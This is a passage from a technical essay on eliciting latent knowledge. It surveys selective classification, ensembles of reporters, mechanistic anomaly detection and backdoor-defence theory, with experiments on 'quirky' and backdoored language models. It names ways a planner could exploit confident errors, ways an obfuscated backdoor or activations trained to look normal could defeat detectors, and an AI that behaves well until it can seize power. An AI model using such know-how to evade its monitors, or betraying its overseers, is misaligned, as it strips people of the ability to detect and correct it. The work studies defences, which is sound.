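Li and colleagues distinguish such harmless changes, which preserve the label, from *semantic shifts*, in which new classes appear. A photograph and a cartoon of a cat, for instance, have the same label. A determinacy judge needs a similar distinction to pass a diamond in orbit and reject one whose atoms someone has exchanged. But a semantic shift does not make a question unclear. "Is this a cat?" has a clear answer for an aeroplane, so even a flawless detector of new classes would reject many clear cases. It could also pass familiar borderline cases, such as the man who is 1.8 metres tall.

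One failure they report would be a partial success for a determinacy judge. Many ImageNet pictures contain several objects, so more than one label fits. Networks classify these pictures with unusually low confidence, so detectors wrongly flag them as coming from outside the training data. But low confidence is appropriate when the question is which single label is right. A determinacy judge should therefore measure something closer to label uncertainty than to novelty. However, networks often give confident labels to inputs unlike anything in their training data, and these are the inputs a planner could exploit.

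### Answering only when every candidate agrees

A network's confidence comes from one function that fits the labels, but many other functions may fit them equally well. We could instead consider all the functions that fit and answer only when they agree.

For example, suppose machines replace a fraction *x* of a diamond's atoms and its owner asks, "Is this the same diamond?" People are sure the answer is "yes" at 0.10 and 0.40, and "no" at 0.70 and 0.90. Suppose also that every candidate rule has a single cut-off, with "yes" up to that point and "no" beyond it. Any cut-off from 0.40 up to, but not including, 0.70 then fits the labels. These rules all give "yes" up to 0.40 and "no" from 0.70, so they agree on 70% of the range. They disagree between 0.40 and 0.70, where the judge should reject the question.

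The candidates may disagree because "the same diamond" has a sharp cut-off at 0.55 that nobody has found, or because it has no definite cut-off at all. The rule doesn't distinguish these cases, but the planner can treat them alike. Agreement among the candidates guarantees a clear answer, provided that they include every admissible translation.

Including one correct translator among the candidates is enough to avoid false answers to clear questions. Certifying that a question is clear also requires including that translator's admissible rivals. For example, if every candidate identifies a diamond by its history, they will all count the diamond as still there after machines have replaced every atom in it. The question will then seem clear, but only because no candidate identifies a diamond by its matter.

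El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) study the rule in detail in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*. They define a *selective classifier* as a pair of functions, one that labels inputs and one that accepts or rejects them. *Coverage* is the probability that the classifier accepts an input, and *risk* is its average error on the inputs it accepts. The *version space* is the set of all rules in a given class that label the training data correctly. Their strategy labels inputs with any rule from the version space and rejects every input on which those rules disagree.

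If the true rule belongs to the class, this strategy never makes a mistake. The true rule fits the training data, so it is in the version space, and any unanimous answer must match it. El-Yaniv and Wiener also prove that no strategy with this guarantee has higher coverage. If two rules fit all the data but disagree about an input, either could be true, so any answer might be wrong. A critic in the 2022 discussion used the same reasoning against repeated extension. The proponents objected that this reasoning would make all statistical learning impossible, but ordinary statistical learning has no guarantee against mistakes.

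This guarantee suits a planner because it holds for each input separately, however the input came about, so even a search over billions of plans cannot find an error. The guarantee on coverage is weaker and applies only to new inputs from the same source as the training data. For a finite class of |*F*| rules and *m* random training examples, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, the share of inputs that the strategy rejects is at most a constant times (|*F*| + ln(1/*δ*))/*m*. *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015) gives the general result that the best possible coverage is 1 minus the probability of the region where rules in the version space disagree.

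In the diamond example, about 100 random labels from the whole range would shrink that region to roughly 2% of it. But if people can label only cases up to 0.40 or from 0.70 upward, even a million labels would still leave the 30% gap in between.

### Learners that can answer "I don't know"

Candidates can also agree about cases unlike the labelled ones. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) illustrates this with an agent that crosses a network of roads. Each road has three known features, and its cost is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights. The agent has found that a road with features (1, 1, 1) costs 3 and one with (1, 0, 0) costs 1. A road with features (0, 1, 1) must cost 2, because its features equal the first road's minus the second's. A road with features (0, 0, 1) could still have any cost.

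This differs from judging by distance. By the same arithmetic, a road with features (100, 0, 0) must cost 100, although it is far from both examples. A road with features (1, 1, 0.9) is very close to the first example, but the data don't determine its cost.

In their framework, an adversary may choose the inputs one at a time. For each input, the learner must either answer accurately or say "I don't know" and then receive the correct answer. The probability of giving even one inaccurate answer must stay below a set limit, and the number of "I don't know" answers must be bounded. With finitely many possible rules and no noise, the learner can keep a list of the rules that fit the answers so far and answer only when they all agree. When they disagree, the correct answer it receives eliminates at least one rule, so a class of *N* rules leads to at most *N* − 1 "I don't know" answers.

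For instance, a bar has ten regular customers. One of them starts a fight whenever he is there, unless another, the peacemaker, is there too. The owner doesn't know which two they are. There are 90 possible pairs, so a learner predicting fights will answer "I don't know" at most 89 times, whereas memorising the outcome for every possible group could take 1,024 labels. Other classes of rule are much harder to learn. If a rule requires every feature in some unknown subset of *n* yes-or-no features, the number of "I don't know" answers can grow like 2 to the power *n*/2, although a learner that may guess makes at most *n* + 1 mistakes.

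Later theorists let learners make a few mistakes so that they could answer "I don't know" less often. That is sensible when each mistake does little harm, but a planner could choose mostly cases the learner gets wrong.

*Reliable prediction*, a page on an alignment wiki, lists this framework among the ways to predict people's answers only where the predictions are reliable and to collect more data elsewhere. But somebody has to provide a label each time the learner outputs "I don't know". People may not know the answer in an unfamiliar future, and there is no correct answer in an unclear one. If a labeller decides that a diamond with 55% of its atoms replaced is still the same diamond, the learner discards every cut-off below 0.55. It will then pass everything up to 0.55, including unclear cases. Labellers therefore need to be able to answer "unclear", and the learner must not discard any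 candidate in response. According to the same page, a system that chooses its own questions may also ask people weird ones instead of informative ones.

### Agreement in trained networks

Checking every setting of a large network that fits the data is usually impractical, so many systems abstain whenever one network's confidence falls below a threshold. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) identifies four reasons these systems fall short of an ideal selective classifier. The data may be noisy, the model may be unable to represent the right function, its confidence may rank wrong answers above right ones, and people have to set the threshold from a limited sample. The ranking errors are the most worrying for a determinacy judge, because a planner can look for futures where the network is confident and wrong.

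*Selective Prediction from Agreement* (Khosravani, 2026) makes the unanimous rule practical by keeping most of the network fixed. The fixed part turns each image into a point in a 512-dimensional space, and the candidates are functions that assign labels to these points. Each candidate's *margin* for a label is how far that label's score exceeds the best rival score. Khosravani assumes that margins cannot change faster than a known rate. For example, if a labelled point has a margin of at least 0.8 and margins change by at most 2 per unit of distance, every candidate must give the same label to all points within a distance of 0.4. The method answers if such bounds leave only one possible label and abstains otherwise.

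Khosravani tested this on 10,000 images of ten kinds of objects, after training the fixed part on separate images. With labels for 50 well-chosen images, the method gave an answer for 80% of the collection. Coverage was 51% with 50 images chosen at random and 14% with 50 chosen by another common method. On a second collection, of photographed house numbers, coverage under the first selection method fell from 78% to 61% as the share of labelled images rose from 0.5% to 5%. Coverage can fall because new labels also change the trained classifier and the bounds that Khosravani computes from it.

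These figures are promising for ordinary images, but they measure only how often the candidates agree, and candidates that agree can still be wrong. The distance also depends on how the fixed part represents images, so Khosravani has to recompute every certificate if the representation changes. This brings back a version of the coordinate problem, because if the fixed part places a diamond with exchanged atoms very close to an ordinary one, every candidate will give them the same label.

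Khosravani also proves that if all candidates already agree on a new case, adding their answer to the training set as if it were a real label leaves the set of candidates unchanged. No candidate conflicts with the added label, so none is ruled out. Extending a concept by repeating this step with the same representation therefore certifies nothing new. The result does not cover rounds that use a new predictor or new sensors.

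### Test cases that someone else chooses

The results on coverage mostly assume that new cases come from the same source as the labelled ones. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) drops this assumption. Its learner receives labelled examples from a distribution *P* and unlabelled test examples from any other distribution *Q*. It must reject few cases from *P* and make few errors on *Q*. In a harder version, an adversary who has seen the trained classifier chooses the test examples, much as a planner might choose futures.

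They point out that an adversary who finds a single error can repeat it as often as it likes, so no classifier can keep its error rate low if it judges each case alone. Their algorithm, Rejectron, therefore looks at the whole set of test examples:

1. Train a classifier *h* on the labelled examples.
2. Search for another classifier that agrees with *h* on the labelled examples but disagrees with it on many test examples.
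3. Reject all cases on which the two disagree.
4. Repeat until no such classifier disagrees with *h* on more than a small fraction *ε* of the test examples that remain.

When the search ends, no rule in the class that fits the labels can disagree with *h* on more than a fraction *ε* of the test examples, because the search would have found it. This includes the true rule, if it is in the class. The same bound limits how many unclear futures are accepted. If two admissible translations are both in the class, the accepted futures on which they disagree make up at most a fraction 2*ε* of the test examples.

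The limit is too loose for a planner that carries out one plan. It depends on the *VC dimension* *d*, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. With *n* labelled and *n* test examples, the guaranteed error on *Q* is at most twice

√(8*d* ln(2*n*)/*n*) + 8 ln(16/*δ*)/*n*.

For a simple class with *d* = 10, a million examples of each kind and a 1% chance of failure, this comes to about 7%. That allows about 68,000 errors in a million futures, and one is enough for the planner to exploit. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, for some classes, no algorithm can make the combined rate of errors and rejections shrink faster than √(*d*/*n*). More examples help, but guaranteeing no errors requires the stricter unanimous rule.

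Coverage also has no useful guarantee in completely new futures. The share of test cases the learner rejects is at most the share of ordinary cases it rejects plus the *total variation distance* between *P* and *Q*, a measure of how little they overlap. When they do not overlap at all, this distance is 1 and the learner may reject everything. In an experiment with handwriting, Goldwasser and colleagues trained on lower-case letters and tested on a mixture of lower and upper case. A simple version of their method accurately classified the letters it accepted, and most of those it rejected were upper case. A capital S is still clearly an S, so rejecting it is safe but reduces coverage.

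### When the right translator is missing

All of these guarantees assume that the true rule is among the candidates. If it is not, the candidates can agree on a false answer. In the learning framework with "I don't know" answers, the labels sometimes reveal that the true rule is missing by eventually eliminating every candidate. But a human simulator matches every label in the familiar cases, so they never eliminate it and the list of candidates never becomes empty.

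El-Yaniv and Wiener's *Agnostic Selective Classification* shows that, under certain conditions, a learner that may abstain can match the best rule in its class on the cases it accepts, even if no rule in the class is perfect. This is useful if the best rule is nearly right, but if the class contains only human simulators, the learner will match one of those.

Mistaken labels can also eliminate the right translator. A strict learner discards a candidate after one conflict with a label, even if the label is wrong. Algorithms for noisy data instead eliminate a rule only if its error rate is higher than that of the best remaining rule, as *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) explains. This works if labelling mistakes are random, but not if people consistently mislabel thefts they cannot see. The human simulator then matches the labels best,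 and the learner may eliminate the direct translator.

Some entrants to the ELK contest suggested training many reporters with different data or random starting points and selecting those that agree with the rest. The Alignment Research Center objected that this can help only if some reporters are already direct translators. Even then, if training favours human simulators, the simulators will tend to agree with each other and the selection will favour them.

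Giving every reporter a veto would be safer than selecting for agreement. If nine out of ten reporters are human simulators and one is a direct translator, selecting for agreement removes the translator. With a veto, the translator alone can block a hidden theft, and nobody needs to know which reporter it is. ARC thinks that getting even one direct translator into the collection would achieve most of ELK's goal. For unclear questions, the collection would also need translators that follow the rival meanings.

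However, a trained collection is only a small sample of the possible candidates. Suppose 1% of the reporters that training produces would answer "no" to some future. Ten independently trained reporters would all answer "yes" about 90% of the time, and we would need 299 for a 95% chance of at least one "no". If training never produces a direct translator, no collection will include one, however large it is. Li and colleagues add that disagreement within such collections becomes less informative as the amount of familiar data grows, because more data reduces uncertainty about the models' parameters but gives no information about what lies outside the data.

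One proposal for creating more variety was to show each reporter a random part of the predictor's internal state, in the hope that some parts would be enough to translate but not to simulate a person. ARC's counterexample is a predictor in which simulating a person requires far fewer internal values than translating does. Almost any part large enough for a translator would then also be large enough for a human simulator.

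### When agreement covers only the familiar cases

Considering more candidates can address the problem of missing translators, but it lowers coverage. In the diamond example, the candidates agree on 70% of the range only because each has a single cut-off. If they could answer "yes" or "no" at each point independently, they would agree only at the four labelled points. Less extreme classes of candidates can have the same problem. El-Yaniv and Wiener show that for classifiers that separate two groups with a straight line or a flat surface, there is a distribution of inputs on which any strategy that never errs must decline to classify practically every input. Coverage is much better for some other distributions, such as mixtures of bell curves.

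For ELK, a simple reporter can reduce coverage to zero. It gives the human simulator's answer when a future is familiar and answers "no" otherwise. This *always-no reporter* matches every label. If it counts as a candidate, no unfamiliar future can receive a unanimous "yes".

People could try to exclude the always-no reporter by limiting how complex a candidate may be. Suppose a human simulator takes 600 units of code, the check for familiarity takes 100, and a direct translator takes 1,000. The always-no reporter combines the simulator and the check, so it takes about 700, and any limit that admits the direct translator also admits it. Christiano and colleagues worry about this situation, in which translating from a large predictor is more complex than simulating a person. Then agreement among all sufficiently simple candidates cannot certify a "yes" outside the familiar cases.

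If the direct translator took only 500 units, a limit of 550 would admit it and exclude the always-no reporter. The limit would also exclude a reporter that used the direct translator in familiar cases and answered "no" elsewhere, since that would take 600 units. Agreement could then cover some unfamiliar futures, and relying on it would be safe if the rival admissible translations also took less than 550 units. Nobody knows how these sizes compare for a real predictor, and more labels from familiar cases cannot settle it, because all of these reporters match every such label.

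## Detecting an unusual mechanism without translating it

People cannot use labels from familiar cases to tell a direct translator from a human simulator. But the predictor may work differently inside when it forecasts a real diamond on camera than when it forecasts a fake one. If people could detect that difference, they could reject a plan without knowing what the predictor's variables stand for. *Mechanistic anomaly detection* tries to do this by flagging cases where a model's output comes from a different internal mechanism than usual.

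### How the strawberry got onto the plate

The idea goes back to the example of an AI that makes a strawberry from scratch. Christiano and colleagues in effect replaced the question "Does this count as a strawberry?" with "Did it come about in the usual way?" Their reasoning resembles a proof by induction. People can recognise a plant that was growing before the AI acted, and they know that its seeds grow into plants of the same kind. Anything linked to the original plant by such steps passes. A strawberry that the AI assembled fails, even if people who examined it would call it a strawberry and eat it. The test therefore rejects some good futures, but nobody has to decide what "strawberry" means for a new kind of object.

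Mechanistic anomaly detection also drops the questions about seeds and plants, which would still require a translator. It checks only whether the process was the same as before. Similarly, a customs officer can notice that a parcel took an unusual route without knowing what is in it.

A history can look ordinary even when something has gone wrong, because a reporter may treat anything people have no concepts for as chance. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a ten-second advert designed by a brilliant marketer to make the viewer value paperclips. Five years later the viewer decides to devote their time to making paperclips, and no step looks wrong. They tentatively suggest comparing many possible versions of the viewer, each of whom saw a different advert. Almost none of the others care about paperclips, which makes this outcome suspicious even if nobody can explain how it came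 about.

The result depends on the alternatives being compared. Christiano and colleagues also imagine that people would slowly go mad in most possible mixtures of air. In a comparison across every mixture, staying sane would look anomalous, so Christiano and colleagues suggest favouring the conditions to which people are adapted. Mechanistic anomaly detection involves a similar choice, because what counts as "usual" is judged against a set of cases that people trust.

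### Explaining a forecast

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* set out the method in 2022:

1. Collect a set *D* of trusted cases, in which nobody has tampered with anything.
2. Find a regularity in the predictor's forecasts for *D*. For example, several cameras keep showing the same diamond in the same place, a pattern across millions of pixels that would hardly ever occur by chance.
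3. Find an explanation *π* of how the predictor's weights produce this regularity.
4. For a new case *x\**, work out how much of the forecast *π* accounts for, and reject the case if it accounts for too little.

The explanation has to concern the weights, because an explanation based on training would not distinguish forecasts of diamonds from forecasts of hacked cameras. The predictor makes both because its developers trained it to match reality.

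To make the last step precise, let *f(x)* be a number that depends on the forecast, and let *E[f]* be its average over *D*. The aim is to find how much of *f(x\*)* − *E[f]* comes from the same reasons that make *f* vary within *D*. Suppose *f* is 1 if the footage shows a diamond and 0 if it doesn't, and the owner wears the diamond on half of all days, so *E[f]* = 0.5. On a normal day with the diamond at home, the difference is 0.5, and *π* accounts for all of it, because light reflects from the stone into the camera. If a thief takes the stone and puts a picture in front of the camera, the difference is still 0.5. But the pedestal is empty, so *π* alone would make *f* equal to 0, a difference of −0.5, and something outside *π* must have contributed the remaining 1.

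A strange input need not be an anomaly in this sense. If the owner launches the vault into orbit, light still reflects from the same stable arrangement of atoms. But a plan that looks ordinary may activate a mechanism that played no part in any trusted case. Checking the mechanism therefore has an advantage over measuring statistical distance from the training data, which would reject the launch.

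If *π* is a set of the predictor's internal connections that can reproduce the forecasts in *D*, a detector can check whether the same connections can also reproduce the forecast for *x\** without anyone knowing what they represent.

### A perfect replica

Suppose a robber replaces the diamond with a fake between two frames of video. The image now stays the same because the robber studied the diamond and made something that looks like it, not because a stable arrangement of atoms reflects the light.

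ARC argues that even a replica with every atom in the right position would be detected. A diamond normally keeps its shape because its atoms sit in deep energy wells, so small disturbances cannot dislodge them. The swap was an enormous disturbance, and it left the arrangement unchanged only because somebody had engineered it to. ARC suggests that if a robber's actions leave the diamond on camera for the normal reason, one could plausibly define those actions as not stealing it.

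The detector can catch the swap only if the predictor represents it. If the later footage would be the same with or without the swap, the predictor may not represent it. Its internal mechanism would then be the normal one, and the detector would have nothing to flag. A cruder fake is easier to catch because the predictor must track it to forecast how it would look under different light.

### What counts as an explanation

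ARC acknowledges that it has no adequate definition of "explanation". It wants a kind of argument, weaker than a proof, that gives a best estimate and that new information can overturn, and it has been trying to formalise such *heuristic arguments*. It doesn't expect a proof that the predictor's weights make diamonds stay put, because a detailed simulation of physics is too complicated for that. Even with a definition, people would have to find explanations for real networks, and ARC sees a good chance that this is impossible. Erik Jenner and several collaborators favour experiments over waiting for a principled definition, but they agree that there is no generally accepted definition of an anomalous mechanism and consider finding one arguably the biggest part of the problem.

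A forecast may also have many normal reasons, and some bad ones may have slipped into the trusted cases. Suppose the footage in *D* shows a diamond for four separate reasons, which account for 60%, 30%, 9.9% and 0.1% of the cases. The rarest is a hacked camera that nobody noticed. People don't know which reasons are bad, but they are confident that bad reasons account for less than a small share *ε* of the cases. ARC proposes to consider every set of reasons that covers at least 1 − *ε* of the trusted cases, and to pass a new case only if every such set also covers it.

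If *ε* is 0.5%, every set must include the three common reasons, so the detector passes cases explained by one of them and rejects the hacked camera. If *ε* is 10%, a set can leave out the 9.9% reason, and the detector also rejects some honest forecasts. ARC gives an extreme example in which a billion equally common kinds of stability keep diamonds in place and *ε* is one in a billion. The detector then cannot distinguish any one of these kinds of stability from tampering.

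This applies the unanimous rule to reasons instead of reporters, and it has the same weakness. If the sets could include or exclude individual cases arbitrarily, one of them would always leave out the new case, and the detector would reject everything. ARC therefore needs a definition that guarantees explanations divide into a limited number of natural parts.

### Finding a backdoor without learning the right answers

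There is some formal evidence that noticing an anomaly can be easier than learning the right answers. It concerns *backdoors*, changes that make a model behave differently on an input called the trigger. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, define a game between an attacker and a defender:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a function *f* from a known class. The function answers 0 or 1 to each input.
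2. A random draw from the distribution determines the trigger *x\**.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function *f\** from the same class. It must differ from *f* at *x\**, but on at most a fraction *ε* of inputs overall.
4. With equal probability, the defender receives either *f* and a random input or *f\** and *x\**, and must say which. The defender may study the function's full description and see its answers to random inputs.

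The order matters because an attacker who saw the trigger before choosing *f* could make *f* answer 1 at the trigger and 0 everywhere else, and make *f\** answer 1 only at some other random input. In either case, the defender would receive a function with a single 1 and an input where it almost certainly answers 0, and could only guess.

If the defender has unlimited time, its best possible chance of winning is 1 − Θ(*dε*), or one half if that is larger, where *d* is the VC dimension of the class and Θ means "up to a constant factor". The defender learns a function from a small sample of the answers, uses it to predict the answer at the given input, and repeats this many times with new samples. If most predictions differ from the actual answer, the defender reports a backdoor. This works because a small sample will usually miss the few inputs that the attacker has changed, so the predictions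 follow *f* even when the defender holds *f\**. For *d* = 10 and *ε* = one in a million, the constants in the proof imply that the defender can win at least 99.98% of games. The VC dimension also governs how hard a class is to learn, so with unlimited time defence is about as hard as learning.

Learning a class of functions and defending it differ when the defender has to be fast. If a fast algorithm can learn a class, a fast defender can protect it, but the converse is false in a model of computation where programs can consult a shared source of random answers. One counterexample is a class of random-looking functions, each of which may have one exception written into its description. No fast algorithm can learn this class, but a fast defender can protect it by checking whether the given input is the exception.

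Decision trees are a more natural example. Evaluating one means starting at the top, checking one yes-or-no feature at each branching, and reading the answer off the leaf. The defender counts the branchings on the path to the input's leaf and rejects the input if there are too many.

To see why, suppose the input reaches a leaf after *j* branchings in *f* and after *k* branchings in *f\**. Any input that matches it on the features checked along both paths gets the same two answers. If the features are independent and equally likely to be yes or no, at least a fraction 2^−(*j*+*k*) of inputs match. Since the functions disagree on the original input, they disagree on all of these, so the fraction can be at most *ε*. With *ε* = 2^−60, *j* + *k* must be at least 60. But in a tree with 1,000 leaves, a random input reaches a leaf after 30 or more branchings with probability at most 1,000/2^30,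 less than one in a million. So *j* is almost always below 30 and *k* above it, and a defender who rejects inputs that reach a leaf after 30 or more branchings will almost never be wrong.

This defense takes no longer than evaluating the tree once and needs no examples, whereas the usual ways of learning a tree need many. That doesn't prove trees can't be learned quickly, and Christiano, Hilton and colleagues know of no natural class that can be defended quickly but not learned quickly.

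Under standard cryptographic assumptions, fast defence is provably impossible for Boolean circuits of polynomial size, a very broad class of programs. The attacker changes the answer to a single input, then scrambles the circuit so thoroughly that no fast defender can do noticeably better than guessing. A defender with unlimited time would succeed easily, so the information is in the circuit but takes too long to extract.

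Milder disguises can also defeat a simple detector that looks for logic gates receiving inputs they rarely receive in normal use. Thomas Read found a formula with a backdoor triggered by a single input, in which every gate receives each possible combination of inputs at least one-eighth of the time. No gate therefore receives an unusual combination at the trigger, although rewriting the formula reveals a part that is almost never active.

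### From backdoors to unclear questions

The decision trees support the circularity argument's idea that a judge can sometimes find a warning sign without working out the answer. The defender finds the leaf's depth, which indicates that something is wrong, without reconstructing *f*.

But the defender starts with a function that already answers the right question and is correct on nearly every input, and people have no such function in ELK. Since there are only two possible answers, a defender who detects a backdoor can get the correct answer by reversing the one given. The predictor in ELK forecasts footage, and gives no answers about health or diamonds that people could reverse.

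Another difference is that the backdoor's trigger is random. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues study backdoors as an analogy for a model that behaves well only during training, and they acknowledge that such a model need not misbehave on a randomly chosen input. The same is true of a planner, because it selects futures for how good they look.

More basically, the game assumes that *f(x\*)* is the right answer. An unclear question has no right answer, so two admissible translations can disagree without either containing a backdoor. The theorems are therefore evidence about detecting hidden thefts. They are evidence about detecting whether a question has a clear answer only if the event that makes it unclear also leaves a trace of its own, as the exception and the deep leaf do.

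### Two reasons for passing the same test

The circuits in the impossibility proof are artificial, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) thinks ordinary training is unlikely to produce that kind of scrambling. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* uses a test for prime numbers to consider a more natural way detection could fail.

The Fermat test for whether *n* is prime picks a random *a* smaller than *n* and checks whether *aⁿ* leaves the remainder *a* when divided by *n*. Every prime passes. Almost every other number fails for most choices of *a*, but the rare *Carmichael numbers* pass for every choice. The smallest is 561 = 3 × 11 × 17, which passes because 2, 10 and 16, each one less than a prime factor, all divide 560.

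Suppose an AI has learned only the Fermat test, and people ask it for a "prime" with another property that is rare among primes but common among other numbers. Its search may well return a Carmichael number. Similarly, a planner that searches for footage of healthy patients may find a future in which the footage looks right for some reason other than the patients being healthy. ARC finds this situation very strange, because the predictor would in some sense not represent whether the patients were healthy.

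There are better tests for primes, such as the Miller–Rabin test, which uses square roots of 1. If *n* is prime, only 1 and −1 leave the remainder 1 when squared and divided by *n*. But 2^140 leaves the remainder 67 when divided by 561, and 67² = 4,489 leaves the remainder 1, so 561 is not prime. However, people used the Fermat test long before anyone found a fast and reliable alternative in the 1970s, and there is no obvious way to derive such an alternative automatically from the Fermat test. Training might likewise produce a predictor long before anyone could build a detector for it.

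ARC knew of no two clearly different mechanisms that every fast method would fail to tell apart. The post still gives only about a 20% chance that a formal version of "different mechanisms are always distinguishable" is both true and enough to rule out tampering. If the formal claim is false, a full translator would not help either, since no fast reporter could tell a real diamond from a faked image. People would have to rely on something else, such as sensors that are harder to fool than the diamond is to protect.

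### Alice and Bob

Experiments can at least show how well simple detectors work on today's models. EleutherAI's *MAD research update* describes "quirky" language models that the research group trained in 2023. These models answer as accurately as they can when a prompt mentions Alice, but follow an unreliable rule when it mentions Bob. In the addition task, Bob's rule adds one to the first digit of the sum, so 12 + 14 gives 36. A detector learns only from Alice examples and must then recognise when the model has switched to Bob's method.

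Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, made detection harder. They suspected that earlier detectors had responded only to the name "Bob", so they used 16 names for each type of character. The trusted examples were questions from the easiest quarter, with four of the Alice-like names. The test examples used new questions from the hardest quarter and twelve other names of each type. This is close to the situation in ELK, where people can label only what they understand. With more names, detection became worse or stayed the same on every task but one.

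They tested many detectors on two models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Some measured how far the model's activations were from those in trusted examples, while others used *attribution patching*, which estimates how much changing each internal part would change the answer. The table gives each task's AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random Bob example as more suspicious than a random Alice example. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The averages are over the detectors that had seen only trusted examples.

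| Task | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Subtraction | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Modular addition | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
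| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Positive or negative sentiment | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.57 |

Detection was easy on arithmetic but not on most other tasks, at least for Llama. Some of Llama's low scores mean little, because it never learned to treat Alice and Bob differently on the tasks about hemispheres, implication and science. But it did learn the difference for populations and sentiment, and detection was still poor. The science task was also unusual because over 99% of its easy statements were true and over 99% of its hard ones were false. The "best" columns overstate what someone could achieve without labelled anomalies, because they wouldn't know which detector to choose.

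Detectors that could also use the unlabelled test examples did better. The best of them averaged 0.94 for Mistral and 0.79 for Llama. These detectors are more useful when people can collect examples and improve a detector over time than when a single bad plan would be a disaster.

It is doubtful whether these detectors found mechanisms at all. EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that none of the methods using attribution patching consistently beat those using only activations. According to EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2*, the distance between the average activations for Alice and for Bob explained the detectors' performance well. So the detectors seem mostly to have measured how much activations differed between the two kinds of prompt, and a small difference can still matter a great deal.

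A later method, from *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026), comes closer to comparing mechanisms. It makes many small random changes to a model's weights and records how much each change affects the model's outputs. If two inputs rely on the same mechanism, a change that disturbs the output for one should tend to disturb the output for the other. The method flags an input if its output does not vary together with the outputs for trusted inputs.

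On language models with backdoors, the new method's AUROC was between 0.98 and 1.00. In one test, a model gave a hostile reply only if a short biography implied that the user was a software engineer. The new method scored 0.98, while four detectors that used activations scored between 0.45 and 0.76. It scored 1.00 on a model trained to make its activations look normal. However, it took about 12 seconds per example on a small language model, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the other detectors. A planner could probably run it on its few best plans but not on millions.

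Keenan and colleagues also separated Alice's additions from Bob's perfectly, using a version of the method that compares all the test examples with each other. But the test questions were no harder than the training questions. Johnston and colleagues had already found perfect detectors for addition, even on harder questions, so this result doesn't show whether the new method would succeed where the old ones failed.

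### An honest defence by nanobots

A detector can also become less useful as it gets better at spotting unusual mechanisms, because some of them are harmless. ARC pointed out that if nobody tries to steal the diamond in the trusted cases, a clever defence against a thief is an unusual reason for the diamond to appear on camera. A good detector might therefore flag the defence as readily as a hacked camera.

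David Matolcsi, who used to work on ARC's theoretical programme, raises this objection in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*. Suppose a robber sends a swarm of nanobots to take the diamond. The AI builds its own swarm and shoots the attackers down, and the diamond falls back into place before it has left the vault. The diamond is safe, but no trusted case contained anything like this. Matolcsi doubts that any boundary could count the hacked camera as anomalous and this battle as normal. He expects false alarms even if the robber only uses a different type of drill, though his former colleagues thought it would take something stranger to cause one.

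Whether a mechanism counts as unusual depends on how finely one describes it. "The AI stopped the thief, so the diamond stayed" covers both the nanobots and a locked door. A description that mentions individual machines would make almost every future look new, while "the AI did what it took to produce good footage" would cover hacked cameras too. Matolcsi makes a similar point about an AI that behaves well only until it can seize power. One could call its eventual betrayal a new mechanism or the same pursuit of power as before. The predictor's weights alone don't determine the right level of description. Someone has to decide which differences matter, and that requires some of the knowledge about people that the method was supposed to avoid.

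ARC often set this question aside by assuming that a slow but trustworthy model *T* gives the right answers. A faster model *U* has learned to give the same answers, but might start to deceive people after training. An anomaly is any case where *U*'s answer differs from the one *T* would give, and the task is to detect anomalies without running *T*. For determinacy, *T* might be a panel of experts who study each future for years before deciding whether "healthy" still applies.

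Matolcsi doubts that having *T* would help much. *U* and *T* may have nothing in common inside, which would defeat the hope of matching parts of one to parts of the other that play the same role. For example, *U* could be a strong chess program and *T* the procedure that works through every possible continuation of the game. They often choose the same move, but Matolcsi can't imagine which of *U*'s activations would correspond to a step in *T*'s exhaustive search. If *T* can also search the internet or consult people, an explanation of why the two agree has to include facts about the internet and those people. A clear definition of an anomaly would therefore not provide a fast way to find one.

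### Tampering by halves

To avoid rejecting honest defences, ARC proposed in a 2022 post using two sensors, such as a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. If the AI defends the diamond in a new way, both readings stay normal because the diamond is safe. If someone tampers with both sensors, the readings agree only because the tamperer planned it. A detector could look for the earliest point where the causes of the two readings meet, and accept new ways of reaching that point.

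Matolcsi describes a later version that relies on how easily tampering goes wrong. If the AI carried out only half of a plan to hack two cameras, one would show the diamond and the other an empty pedestal. Half of an honest defence might also fail to stop the thief from taking the diamond, but both cameras would show the empty pedestal. A detector could use the predictor to check what the sensors would show if only part of the plan were carried out, and reject the plan if any part alone would make them disagree.

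Matolcsi considers this a clever idea but sees four weaknesses:

- Nobody has worked out how to remove parts of a plan in a principled way, or how heuristic arguments would help. If one removes parts of the explanation instead, it is unclear what should happen when the part removed is "gravity is constant".
- The number of partial plans doubles with each action, so a plan with 40 actions has about a trillion. Matolcsi worries less about this because an efficient search might be enough.
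- An AI could hire people to do the tampering or build another AI for it. Half of the hiring process would probably lead to no tampering at all, so the sensors would never disagree.
- If the robber also attacks the cameras, an honest AI has to defend them. Half of its defence would leave some cameras hacked and others not, so the detector would reject an honest plan. ARC has no solution to this yet.

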